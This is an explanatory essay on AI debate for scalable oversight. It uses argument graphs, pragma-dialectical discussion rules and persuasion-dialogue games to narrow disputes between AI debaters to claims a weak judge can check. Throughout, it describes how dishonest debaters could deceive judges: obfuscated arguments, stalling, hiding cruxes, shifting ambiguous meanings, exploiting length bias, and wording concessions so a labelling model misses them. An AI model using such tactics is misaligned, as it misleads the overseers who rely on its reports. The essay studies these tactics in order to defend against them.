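# Using formal argumentation to find checkable cruxes in disputes between AI systems

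## Why a weak judge needs the dispute narrowed

Formal argumentation is a branch of logic and computer science that represents a dispute as a set of arguments and the attacks between them, then uses those attacks to determine which arguments survive. It has mostly been applied to legal reasoning and to programs that must draw conclusions from conflicting information. It may also help in AI safety, when two AI systems disagree about something that their overseer cannot judge directly. The dispute then needs to be narrowed to a smaller claim that the overseer can check, and a formal record of the dispute is one way to look for that claim.

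The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how to reward the right behaviour in systems that know more, or can do more, than the people supervising them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole quantitative social science project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and write up the most surprising one. Nobody told it not to, and the finished paper could look fine. Developers train models on human judgments of such work, so a judge who misses the fault rewards the model for it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to get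 harder as the capability gap widens, so they plan to use AI systems in the oversight itself.

### The debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) of OpenAI suggested that the help could come from an opponent. They describe a game in which two AI systems, the debaters, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The judge is a person in the original proposal, but many later experiments use a weaker model. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose whatever the other gets wrong. The proposal depends on the empirical assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

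Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Now the judge only has to find out how long a passport takes, instead of comparing the beaches, temperatures and air fares of two destinations. The judge's certainty would have been a bad guide to when to stop, since the judge favored Bali after the second statement and Alaska after the third. Instead, they let the exchange run until one debater expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind, and resigns.

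A debate of this kind follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and a debater who abandons that line halfway loses. The line is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters are strong enough to find the best move at each turn.

In arithmetic, a dispute can be narrowed to exactly one checkable claim. Suppose Alice says there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second group. She then puts one prime at 12 or 13 and one at 14 or 15. Bob disputes the last pair, and she has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks that claim without having to count any primes. For a range of a billion numbers, the same game takes about thirty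 halvings, and Irving and colleagues intend it for ranges that nobody could count directly.

This works because a false total must contain a false half. Questions about vacations or the soundness of a research paper carry no such guarantee, so the debaters' choices determine whether the debate narrows to a small claim, and it may not. Li and colleagues still describe the aim as zooming in on flaws until a human can judge what is left, but they count as a major obstacle the obfuscated argument, a dishonest argument that the opponent cannot efficiently refute. The only experiment in the 2018 paper did not use language. Debaters showed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only six of them, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

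### What an opponent adds, and what it leaves undone

Finding out what the second debater contributes requires removing it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) call the resulting setup consultancy. A single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. The researchers meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's ratings. In that worst case, raters who cannot tell true from false teach the model to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

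Michael and colleagues had people, many of them from New York University's debate team, argue about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could reveal short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which one expert argued alone. The debates were also about a third shorter. In 52% of the errors under consultancy, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, and there was no opponent to point it out. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the difference between the two formats disappeared.

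Judging remains hard even when stronger models debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about little-known technologies, with three turns of at most 100 words for each debater. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy, which has no opposing debater, did not improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This supports having an opponent, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%, and they were still wrong about two times in five after the debate. Weaker models did not benefit reliably as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

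One difficulty is that the judge still has to weigh two whole cases. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but critiques sometimes could not say enough. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a mathematical model of debate in which a dishonest debater can also mislead the judge by stalling. The debater raises a problem that sounds serious, the honest side spends its turns explaining it away, and the judge runs out of patience while still under the wrong impression. A word limit reduces how much the judge must read, but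 it does not make debaters use those words on the points that matter.

### Decisive claims and checkable claims

The crux of a dispute is the point on which it depends. Work on AI oversight takes the term from Double Crux, a technique for disagreements between people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) published in 2016. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about, such that each would change their mind about A if they learned they were wrong about B. If A is that schools should require uniforms, B might be that uniforms blur class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. Once both people agree that whether schools should require uniforms depends on whether uniforms blur class distinctions, they can investigate the second question together.

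The technique depends on good faith, because people who argue to win have a reason to hide their crux. As Sabien describes in the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, they bury it among eleven supporting points and let the opponent waste time on the others. The handbook also concedes that the method had not yet been formally studied.

Debaters in the 2018 game argue to win, so they may prefer to withhold their cruxes from an overseer who asks for them. To avoid this problem, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, have two models that disagree look for the crux together, and either may adopt the other's answer. The models extract the crux, defined as "a disputed premise, inference step, or subquestion", from the mismatch between their arguments. The protocol assumes models that generally follow their instructions, and Jiang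 and colleagues accept that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat it as easily as it would defeat debate. Their definition also does not require that the outcome depend on the crux, or that the judge be able to check it.

For a judge, it is more useful to define a crux more strictly, as a disputed claim whose resolution would settle the main question or change a party's answer to it. The definition includes the first condition because some debaters will never change their answers, whatever comes to light. A claim is checkable if the judge can settle it reliably with the time, skill and tools they have, so whether a claim is checkable depends on the judge. For example, someone who can learn nothing from reading a program may learn a good deal from running it.

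A claim can be decisive or checkable without being both. Suppose a couple disagree about buying a used car. They agree that the decision depends on whether the gearbox will last the winter, but they can't find that out in the seller's driveway. They also disagree about whether the tyres are from last year. They can check that by reading the date on the sidewall, but the answer won't change either person's mind about buying the car.

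CFAR allows for the first situation. A crux need not be concrete or discoverable, and if it is not, the two people start again from B and look for a C, then a D, until they reach something they can research or test. CFAR also describes the second situation, in which you fidget while somebody spends ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed your mind. An AI debater could keep giving a weak judge correct proofs of such side points.

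Kovařík and Carey give an example in which a checkable claim becomes decisive during the debate. Two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect one pixel. At the outset, no single pixel would settle much. Then one debater says that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on a white cat. Eventually they disagree about whether a particular pixel is brown or white, and a white pixel would rule out a brown ear. That pixel matters because earlier statements tied it to the answer, but the link is weaker than it seems. A brown pixel shows that the cat's advocate made a false statement, but the picture could still show a white cat with a brown collar. The judge knows who lost the debate, but can infer what is in the picture only by trusting that the honest side would not have needed the falsehood.

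### Two theories of argument

Judging how much a large claim depends on a small one requires an account of how arguments affect each other. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) set out to study the mechanism people use in argumentation and to find ways of implementing it on computers. The resulting theory leaves out the content of arguments. It represents each argument as a point in a graph and each attack as an arrow from one point to another, and uses the arrows to determine which arguments one can accept. In the vacation debate, Bali attacks Alaska, the late passport attacks Bali, and the expedited service attacks the late passport. Nothing attacks the expedited service, so one accepts it, rejects the late passport, accepts Bali and rejects Alaska. Without the expedited service, the other three results reverse. The graph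 therefore shows that the choice depends on how fast the passport office works, and one can see this without any opinion about the destinations. Researchers have begun to use such graphs with language models, for instance in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026).

The other theory is pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in the Netherlands from the 1970s. It describes how a reasonable discussion proceeds, including who has to defend what, when a party may raise a doubt, and when a party must give up a point. Its centrepiece is the critical discussion, an ideal model with four stages. The two theories have rather different origins. Van Eemeren and Verheij recount in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective* that the study of argumentation that took off in the 1970s often defined itself against formal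 logic, which then had few tools for arguments as people actually conduct them. The theories complement each other here because rules of discussion can produce a clean set of arguments, and Dung's method takes such a set as given and computes what follows from it.

That last feature is one reason why Kovařík and Carey set the graphs aside. They write that the literature on argumentation frameworks "seems less relevant" to AI debate because it focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, in which one can retract claims, and because it assumes that the language and structure of the arguments are already there. They wanted to study the connection between arguments and an underlying model of the world. However, they found Henry Prakken's work on persuasion dialogues, which has rules for how each statement changes a speaker's commitments, particularly suitable.

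The objection about retraction looks answerable. The debaters in the 2018 game may not take anything back, but a graph would track the judge's conclusion, which changes constantly as new statements arrive, from Bali to Alaska and back to Bali. The objection about structure is much harder to answer. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) raises a related limitation, that Dung's theory assumes static relationships between fixed arguments, and points to later frameworks that construct arguments from a knowledge base. Those frameworks help explain where the arguments come from, but a knowledge base can be wrong too, so a graph with every arrow in the right place can still rest on a false claim.

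An answer to Kovařík and Carey would have to show three things. First, someone can turn a real exchange between models into a faithful graph, even when one of the debaters would benefit from a distorted one. Second, the judge can check the claim that the graph identifies against evidence from outside the debate. Third, judges who check that claim reach the true answer more often than judges who spend the same time reading the transcript, or who simply ask the debaters what their disagreement depends on.

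So far, the procedure for narrowing a dispute is only a proposal that combines parts from separate literatures. The overseer first sets rules that require the debaters to state their positions, answer each other's objections and stay bound by what they have said. A person or a model then draws the exchange as a graph of arguments and attacks. A semantics, a rule for deciding which arguments one can accept together, determines the main answer's current standing. The next step is to search the disputed parts of the graph for a claim that, once settled, would fix or overturn that standing. If the judge can check the claim, they check it and enter the result in the graph; if not, the debaters argue about that claim alone to look for a smaller one. Finally, the overseer tests the procedure on questions with known answers and compares its results with those of judges who only read the debate.

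## Setting the rules of the exchange

Before two AI systems argue, the overseer has to decide what each may do and what each must answer for. Pragma-dialectics has a model for this, called the critical discussion. Analysts use it as a standard, comparing real arguments with it to find the parts that help resolve a disagreement. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst did not intend it to describe how people argue.

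Suppose a company wants to run a script that removes old accounts from its customer database. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, have read the script. Alice thinks it is safe to run and Bob does not. The judge is a manager who cannot read code but can search the company's records.

### The four stages

In the confrontation stage, the parties establish what they disagree about. Alice puts forward the standpoint that the script is safe, and Bob either doubts it or claims that the script is unsafe. Whoever advances a standpoint has to defend it on request, so Alice bears a burden of proof in both cases, while Bob bears one only if he claims that the script is unsafe.

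In the opening stage, Alice and Bob decide who will defend which standpoint, and they agree on the rules and on the premises both will take for granted. The party who defends a standpoint is its protagonist, and the party who tests it is the antagonist. In the argumentation stage, the protagonist gives reasons and the antagonist accepts or questions them, so the protagonist may have to give more. In the concluding stage, they establish the result. They have resolved the dispute if the arguments have led Alice to withdraw her standpoint or Bob to withdraw his doubt. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst distinguish resolving a dispute from settling it, as a referee does with a ruling that one side still thinks is wrong.

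The model also restricts which speech acts (things people do by speaking) belong in each stage. The parties use assertions to state a standpoint, to argue for it, and at the end to uphold or withdraw it. They commit themselves by accepting or rejecting a standpoint, taking up a challenge to defend one, and agreeing to premises. The only requests allowed are challenges to defend a standpoint and requests for reasons or clarification, which excludes orders and threats. Either party can define or clarify a term at any stage. Expressions of feeling do not count as moves because they commit nobody to anything.

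### Deciding in advance what the judge can check

The opening stage matters most for a weak judge. *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (Visser, 2014) describes two checks that the parties agree on before they argue. If the antagonist challenges a premise, the parties check whether it is on their list of shared starting points. If the antagonist challenges the step from the premise to the standpoint, the parties use an agreed method to decide whether the premise would justify the standpoint. In Visser's version, the list must contain at least one statement and cannot change during the game, and a premise that is not on it fails even if it is true.

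That is too strict when the debaters know far more than anyone could list beforehand. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's fuller model also lets the parties agree on ways to test a statement that is not on the list, for instance by consulting a reference work or making an observation together. Alice and Bob might agree on these points:

- The script is unsafe if it would delete a paying customer's account.
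- An account with a charge more than sixty days after its closing date belongs to a paying customer.
- The judge may search the payment log, and both debaters will accept what the search finds.

The debaters have to agree on what a result would mean as well as on how to get it. Without the sixty-day rule, Alice could dismiss any late charge as a final bill, and the search would settle nothing.

In an ordinary critical discussion, the parties need to agree only with each other on their premises, because each is trying to convince the other. Two AI systems could easily share a premise that is false or that the judge cannot assess. The judge therefore needs a say in the list of agreed premises, but pragma-dialectics does not give the judge one.

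The debaters may also fail to agree on a test. One of them may expect to lose it, or they may share too few premises to begin, as in what philosophers call deep disagreement. The judge could then impose some premises. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) allows for this by giving each dialogue a context, a body of knowledge that its participants can't dispute. In a legal dispute, the context might be the relevant laws.

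### From an ideal to a game

A computer can enforce the rules of a game but not an ideal of reasonableness. Visser turns the argumentation stage into a game that both people and artificial agents could eventually play. The game has only one standpoint and one argument for it, and the antagonist may doubt the argument but not argue for the opposite standpoint.

The protagonist starts by giving the argument. The antagonist can accept it, challenge its premise, or challenge the link between the premise and the standpoint. The protagonist answers a challenge by calling for the matching check or by retracting the argument. If the argument passes the check, the antagonist can accept it or challenge whichever part is still untested. If the argument fails, the antagonist claims a successful attack and the protagonist has to retract. No player may make exactly the same move twice, so the game soon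 ends. Visser admits that the game has little value as something to play, and intends it as a base to which others can add the complications of real discussions.

Each player has a commitment store, a public list of the statements the player has to stand by. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. Everyone can read both stores, but each player's moves change only that player's own store. A program can determine whether a move is legal from the previous move, the stores and the results of the agreed checks, without access to what a player privately believes.

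Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe define a persuasion dialogue as one that aims to resolve a conflict between points of view verbally, with each participant trying to change the others' minds. They distinguish what a participant has asserted from what the participant has only conceded. Participants have to defend their assertions when challenged, but not their concessions, which makes it easier to grant minor points.

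Prakken reviews games of this kind and lists the moves they share. A player can claim something, ask why, give a reason, concede, retract, or ask for the other player's opinion. Claims, reasons and concessions add statements to the speaker's store of commitments, and a retraction removes one. Asking why leaves the stores unchanged but calls for a reason or a retraction in reply. In many of these games, unlike Irving and colleagues' debate game, players can return to an earlier move and try a different reply.

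The table shows how Alice and Bob's dispute might run under such rules. It leaves out the starting points, which are in both stores throughout. It also follows the versions of the game in which a counterargument commits the speaker to its conclusion.

| Move | What happens | Alice's commitments | Bob's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice claims that the script is safe. | Safe | None |
| 2 | Bob asks why. | Safe | None |
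| 3 | Alice gives a reason: it deletes closed accounts and no others. | Safe; deletes only closed accounts | None |
| 4 | Bob concedes that reason. | Safe; deletes only closed accounts | Deletes only closed accounts |
| 5 | Bob argues that the script is unsafe, since some closed accounts belong to paying customers. | Safe; deletes only closed accounts | Deletes only closed accounts; unsafe; some closed accounts are paying |
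| 6 | Alice asks why he thinks those customers are paying. | Safe; deletes only closed accounts | Deletes only closed accounts; unsafe; some closed accounts are paying |
| 7 | Bob gives a reason: the log shows charges more than sixty days after closing. | Safe; deletes only closed accounts | Deletes only closed accounts; unsafe; some closed accounts are paying; late charges |
| Check | The judge searches the log and finds 212 late charges. | Safe; deletes only closed accounts; late charges | Deletes only closed accounts; unsafe; some closed accounts are paying; late charges |
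| 8 | Alice retracts her claim that the script is safe. | Deletes only closed accounts; late charges | Deletes only closed accounts; unsafe; some closed accounts are paying; late charges |

Bob concedes in move 4 what the script does, so the judge does not need to read the code. By move 7, a program could compare the stores and list the statements that only one debater accepts. Of these, the judge can look up only the one about late charges. The stores do not show how much depends on that statement. If Bob had also argued that the script would take the website down, a search that found no late charges would not have settled the main question.

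Games like this regulate real disagreements. *Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010) contrasts them with games whose two players are only a metaphor for a computation. The Grounded Discussion Game, which explains why an argument in a finished graph is accepted, is closer to the computational kind.

Designers also have to decide whether debaters accept a claim by not challenging it. Prakken describes a 1979 system by Jim Mackenzie in which a claim commits the speaker, and also commits the listener until the listener challenges it. This rule would narrow a dispute quickly, because every unanswered point would count as agreed. It would also reward a debater for making more claims than the opponent has words to answer. Mackenzie's system also lets players exchange unrelated claims for as long as they like. Requiring each move to reply to an earlier one prevents this, but players can still ask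 "why?" endlessly. Prakken notes that designers generally can't prove that a dialogue will end unless the players must take their premises from the context or from what they already believe.

No rule made Alice retract the right thing, or retract at all. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the players' own commitments determine who wins, so a debater who never gives in cannot lose. He contrasts this with dialogues in which a third party can decide the outcome, as when a court convicts a suspect who still maintains his innocence. An overseer of AI debaters needs a dialogue of the second kind, though by van Eemeren and Grootendorst's standard the judge would settle the dispute without resolving it.

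### Rules learned from abuse

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, instead began with the 2018 debate game, had people play it with physics problems, and changed the rules as they found ways to abuse them. To get judges who were careful but not expert, they kept people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from their weak points. Barnes and Christiano responded by requiring each debater to state an explicit set of claims, to which the opponent could object. One claim and the objection to it then became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate. This requirement resembles the pragma-dialectical duty to defend a standpoint on request. However, a protagonist in a critical discussion has to deal with the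 antagonist's doubts about the argument, whereas a debater under these rules never has to answer the objections that nobody selects. Following only one objection gives the judge less to read, but the result depends heavily on which one is selected.

Barnes and Christiano at first chose at random which debater would select the next question. A dishonest debater could then return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. They later deducted a small part of a debater's score in exchange for the right to choose. If neither debater will accept the deduction, the debate ends, and if both will, one is picked at random. Visser's ban on repeated moves addresses the same abuse, but a fluent model can get around a ban on exact repeats by rewording the question. The deduction applies to reworded questions too, but it also applies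 to honest doubts, which an antagonist in a critical discussion can raise without penalty.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. A debater could make a vague statement early on and later give it whichever meaning suited the point under discussion. Barnes and Christiano's remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which does not know where the debate has gone since. A dishonest debater must either work out the details in advance, which lets the opponent attack them, or risk a contradiction that the opponent can show to the judge. People can't be copied this way, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer instead.

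Pragma-dialectics also lets either party ask for clarification at any time, but relies on the speaker to answer honestly. Questioning a copy of the speaker makes a dishonest clarification less useful, because the copy cannot tell which answer would help the speaker's case. The copy's answers also supplement the commitment store, which records what a debater said but not what the debater meant.

A set of true claims can still give a false impression, and an opponent who has to pick one claim to dispute will find that each is true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a side question to each round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The opponent can choose to argue about this question and explain why the claims mislead. In Visser's game, the equivalent move is to challenge the link between a premise and a standpoint, and he assumes that some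 external method can decide whether the link is sound. Barnes and Christiano had no such method for physics arguments in English, so their debaters had to argue about the link too.

Because some physics problems were unclear, Barnes and Christiano also let the debaters ask a third person what a problem meant. That person answered without seeing the debate, which served part of the purpose of the opening stage in the pragma-dialectical model. The debaters also needed to express degrees of uncertainty, but in that model a party to a critical discussion can only be for a statement, against it or in doubt. If only winning counts, a debater who puts a claim at 99.99% will beat an honest opponent who puts it at 98% whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities.

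They do not report how much each rule helped. The rules also did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw.

### Whether language models keep to the rules

Researchers have built several systems that give language models rules from argumentation theory, but the results are more informative about how people respond to the models than about how well the models follow the rules. In *ARGSBASE*, Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) had a user discuss a topic with two models while a third moderated according to pragma-dialectical principles. The moderator struggled to apply all the turn-taking rules, so the researchers moved some into ordinary code, such as the rule that nobody speaks twice in a row. The moderator chooses the next speaker only when no fixed rule applies. The models were also instructed to point out fallacies, but they tended to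 change the subject or emphasise more relevant claims instead. All twelve people who tried the system found it easy to use. Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts reflect the theory only loosely.

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of a dialogue game descended from Mackenzie's. In early tests the model challenged almost every statement its opponent made, and the original rules did not handle concessions well, so the researchers limited the number of questions and told the model to concede when it ran out of arguments. Ten of the 28 people who debated this version conceded, compared with one of the ten who debated ordinary ChatGPT. The samples were small and the two systems differed in more than their rules, but the result gives some reason to worry that rules that make a debater orderly may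 also make it more persuasive, whether or not it is right.

The fullest test of Prakken's game is PERSUASIO, a platform described in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). It ran 192 debates about British politics between people, between models, or between a person and a model. A model labelled each sentence as a claim, a concession or another kind of move, and updated the commitment stores.

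The models often mislabeled moves, scoring between 0.60 and 0.62 on F1, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, across sixty test sentences. Many of the errors came from confusing asking why with asking for an opinion, and neither move changes anyone's commitments. But even when Robinson and colleagues left out both kinds of question, GPT-4o scored only about 0.75 on the moves that do change commitments. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but a single misread concession can end a debate or add a claim the debater never accepted to its commitment store.

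PERSUASIO also shows that winning under the rules differs from persuading readers. Readers ranked all nine model set-ups above all thirteen human debaters for persuasiveness. When Robinson and colleagues ranked the models and humans by wins under the rules, a human came first and half of the top ten were human. The ranking by wins is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems, because each model decided for itself whether it had conceded or retracted its main claim. A stubborn model could therefore rank higher than one that recognised a good argument.

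Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, looked at a model with no such rules. They told ChatGPT they hoped to persuade their parents to buy them a new smartphone, and it responded with a strategy. They found fault with the response at every stage of a critical discussion. It did not question the user's position or ask for the reasons behind it, its arguments all favoured one side, and the standpoint never changed. They call the example anecdotal, and a user who asks for help with persuasion has arguably not asked for a critical discussion.

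### Debaters who want to win

The critical discussion is an ideal for people who want to resolve a disagreement, but a debater trained to win may not want to. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst knew that their rules work only if the discussants are willing and able to reason and their circumstances allow it.

The formal games require less goodwill from the players than the ideal does. Prakken treats two-party persuasion as a zero-sum game, in which one player's win is the other's loss, and does not assume that players believe what they commit to. A defendant can maintain his innocence while knowing he is guilty, and the court can still hold him to his earlier statements. Code can enforce turn-taking, legal replies and limits on repetition just as easily when a debater is hostile.

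Other rules depend on what a debater believes. Some of the games that Prakken reviews allow an agent to assert only what it can support from its own beliefs, after considering the counterarguments it knows. An overseer who cannot read a model's beliefs cannot enforce this rule. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system that instructs its agents to value intellectual honesty over rhetorical victory. That may help with models that follow instructions, but it does not enforce honesty, and training that rewards winning would work against it.

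The objection is therefore strongest in the opening stage, which depends on agreement. If Alice expects the payment log to count against her, she can refuse the search or insist on a definition of a paying customer that makes the result useless. The judge could ask both systems to propose tests before either knows which answer it will have to defend. If the systems have already chosen their answers, this would not work, and the judge would have to impose a test without knowing much about the subject. Barnes and Christiano had someone who had not seen the debate decide what their physics problems meant, which suggests that part of the opening stage does not need the debaters' consent.

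The language-model experiments provide little evidence either way, because Turkstra and colleagues, de Wynter and Yuan, and Robinson and colleagues all prompted existing models rather than training them to win under the rules. A model trained against PERSUASIO's labels might learn to word a concession so that the labelling model missed it. The designers could prevent some of this by making debaters choose each move from a fixed list, as in Prakken's notation, instead of inferring the move from free text. Someone would still have to decide whether two differently worded statements amount to the same commitment, and a debater trained to win would have an incentive to make that difficult.

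## Writing the dispute as arguments and attacks

Rules and commitment stores keep a debate orderly, but the judge still has only a list of moves, which doesn't show how the statements bear on each other. A graph does show this. To draw one from a transcript, someone has to split the text into arguments and decide which arguments attack which others. They may also add support links, and they should mark anything uncertain or still in dispute.

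### A disputed patch

Suppose Alice and Bob now disagree about whether it is safe to merge a patch (a small change) into a program that several people maintain. The judge can read a few lines of code when someone points to them, but cannot review the whole patch.

Alice's evidence is that the patch passed its tests. Bob replies that the tests never cover simultaneous writes, in which two users save data at the same moment and some of it is lost. Alice says a lock prevents this by making one write wait for the other, and Bob says the code releases the lock too early. Bob also objects that the patch breaks old clients, which are earlier versions of the app that connect to the program. Alice answers that the old clients are retired and that they use other code anyway. Bob accepts that they are retired but not that they use other code.

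| Label | Speaker | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Alice | The patch is safe to merge because the tests pass. | None |
| b | Bob | The tests never cover simultaneous writes, which lose data. | a |
| c | Alice | A lock prevents simultaneous writes. | b |
| d | Bob | The code releases the lock before the write. (Disputed, but the judge can read the code.) | c |
| g | Bob | Old clients break. | a |
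| h | Alice | Old clients are retired. (Agreed.) | g |
| i | Alice | Old clients use other code. (Disputed.) | g |

Formally, the graph is a pair consisting of the set of arguments {a, b, c, d, g, h, i} and the set of attacks {(b, a), (c, b), (d, c), (g, a), (h, g), (i, g)}. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) describes a method that starts from such a pair and checks by computer whether a debater has a winning strategy. A program of this kind can't detect an argument or attack that was left out of the graph.

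The disputed marks in the table concern facts. It can also be unclear whether an arrow belongs in the graph, for example when the code does release the lock early but this may not defeat c. A graph that records either kind of doubt is called an incomplete framework.

Support links are optional. In the table, each reason sits inside the argument it supports, so attack arrows are enough. With support links, "the tests pass" could be a separate argument with a support arrow to "the patch is safe". Whoever draws the graph then has to say how support and attack combine. Under a common rule, an argument that supports an attacker also counts as an attacker.

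### What an attack can hit

The ASPIC+ framework adds the contents of arguments, which Dung's theory leaves out. *Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025), a course reader from Utrecht, describes the framework in full.

An ASPIC+ argument applies rules to premises until it reaches a conclusion. Nobody can attack a premise that is an axiom, but all other premises, called ordinary premises, are open to attack. If the inputs to a strict rule are true, its output must be true. A defeasible rule gives a good reason for its output but allows exceptions. Alice's argument a has the ordinary premise that the tests pass, a defeasible rule that patches which pass their tests are safe, and the conclusion that this patch is safe.

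Bob can therefore attack a in three places. He can undermine it by denying that the tests pass. He can undercut it by arguing that the rule does not apply here, which neither disputes the premise nor shows that the patch is unsafe. Or he can rebut it with a separate argument that the patch is unsafe. He can't attack a strict step or its conclusion, so if Alice's last step were strict, he would have to attack an earlier part of her argument.

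In the example, b undercuts a, because Bob accepts that the tests pass but denies that this shows much. The argument about old clients, g, rebuts a. Alice undermines g by saying that old clients use other code, since g assumes that the patch affects them. She also undercuts g by saying that old clients are retired, because breaking something that nobody uses is no reason to reject a patch. Her argument about the lock, c, undermines b's assumption that simultaneous writes can happen. Bob's reply, d, undercuts c, because he grants that there is a lock but points out that a lock prevents simultaneous writes only if the code holds it during the write.

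Each kind of attack calls for a different check by the judge. When one argument undermines another, the judge can look up a factual premise, such as which code the old clients use. With an undercut, the premises are not in dispute, and the judge has to find out whether this case is an exception, which for d means reading the order of two operations. A rebuttal is the least helpful because it sets one whole case against another, so the judge has to weigh them or wait for the debaters to attack something more specific.

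A rebuttal also works in both directions. Since g is a reason to think the patch unsafe and a is a reason to think it safe, each rebuts the other. ASPIC+ resolves this by ranking arguments. An attack on a premise or conclusion fails if its target outranks the attacker, but an undercut succeeds whatever the ranking. The one-way arrows from g to a, from c to b and from i to g therefore assume that the attacker ranks higher. The other three arrows are undercuts, so they don't depend on the ranking.

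Someone has to supply the ranking, and the ranking can decide the dispute. Prakken gives the example of a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may exclude people who misbehave, but it may not exclude professors. The rule about excluding people who misbehave ranks highest, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour ranks lowest. The library may exclude the professor if one compares only the last rule in each argument, but not if one compares the arguments' weakest parts. Prakken reports that comparing last rules seems right for legal reasoning and comparing weakest parts seems right for reasoning about facts. The overseer should choose the method in the opening stage, because once the debaters can see the graph, each will prefer whichever method favours its side.

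### How well language models draw the graph

Recovering arguments from text is called argument mining. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) divides it into small steps, each with its own prompt. The model lists the parts of the text that belong to the argument, merges parts that repeat or continue one another, and rewrites each part so that it makes sense alone. It then picks out the main conclusion, finds the parts that directly support or attack it, and repeats the search for each of those parts until there is nothing left to attach. Later steps add unstated premises and separate undercuts from other attacks.

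On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the system identified the right conclusion 92.5% of the time and was about 81% accurate on the links. It did far worse on student essays, scoring 0.4 out of 100 for finding links. Much of this was due to strict marking, which counted a part only if it matched the human annotators' wording exactly. When the researchers supplied the correct parts, the score rose to 22.9 on the essays and 51.5 on abstracts of medical trials. This suggests that dividing up the text is a large part of the difficulty, and an overseer can reduce it by making debaters number their claims as they go. The graphs also varied considerably between runs.

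Finding attacks seems harder than finding support. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, gave Gemini 2.5 models 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays and asked whether the first supported the second, attacked it or did neither. Their best method had an F1 score of 0.63 for support and 0.43 for attack. The test included only 42 attacks, so the attack score is rough, and single-author essays may be a poor guide to debates, where people constantly attack each other's arguments.

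Parliamentary debates are a closer match. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026), experts in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments, mostly from European Parliament debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same label as the experts for 74% of the pairs. The experts agreed with each other on only 76.6%, so many of the model's apparent errors may be cases where reasonable people differ. Stronger models have appeared since, but they can't remove such disagreement.

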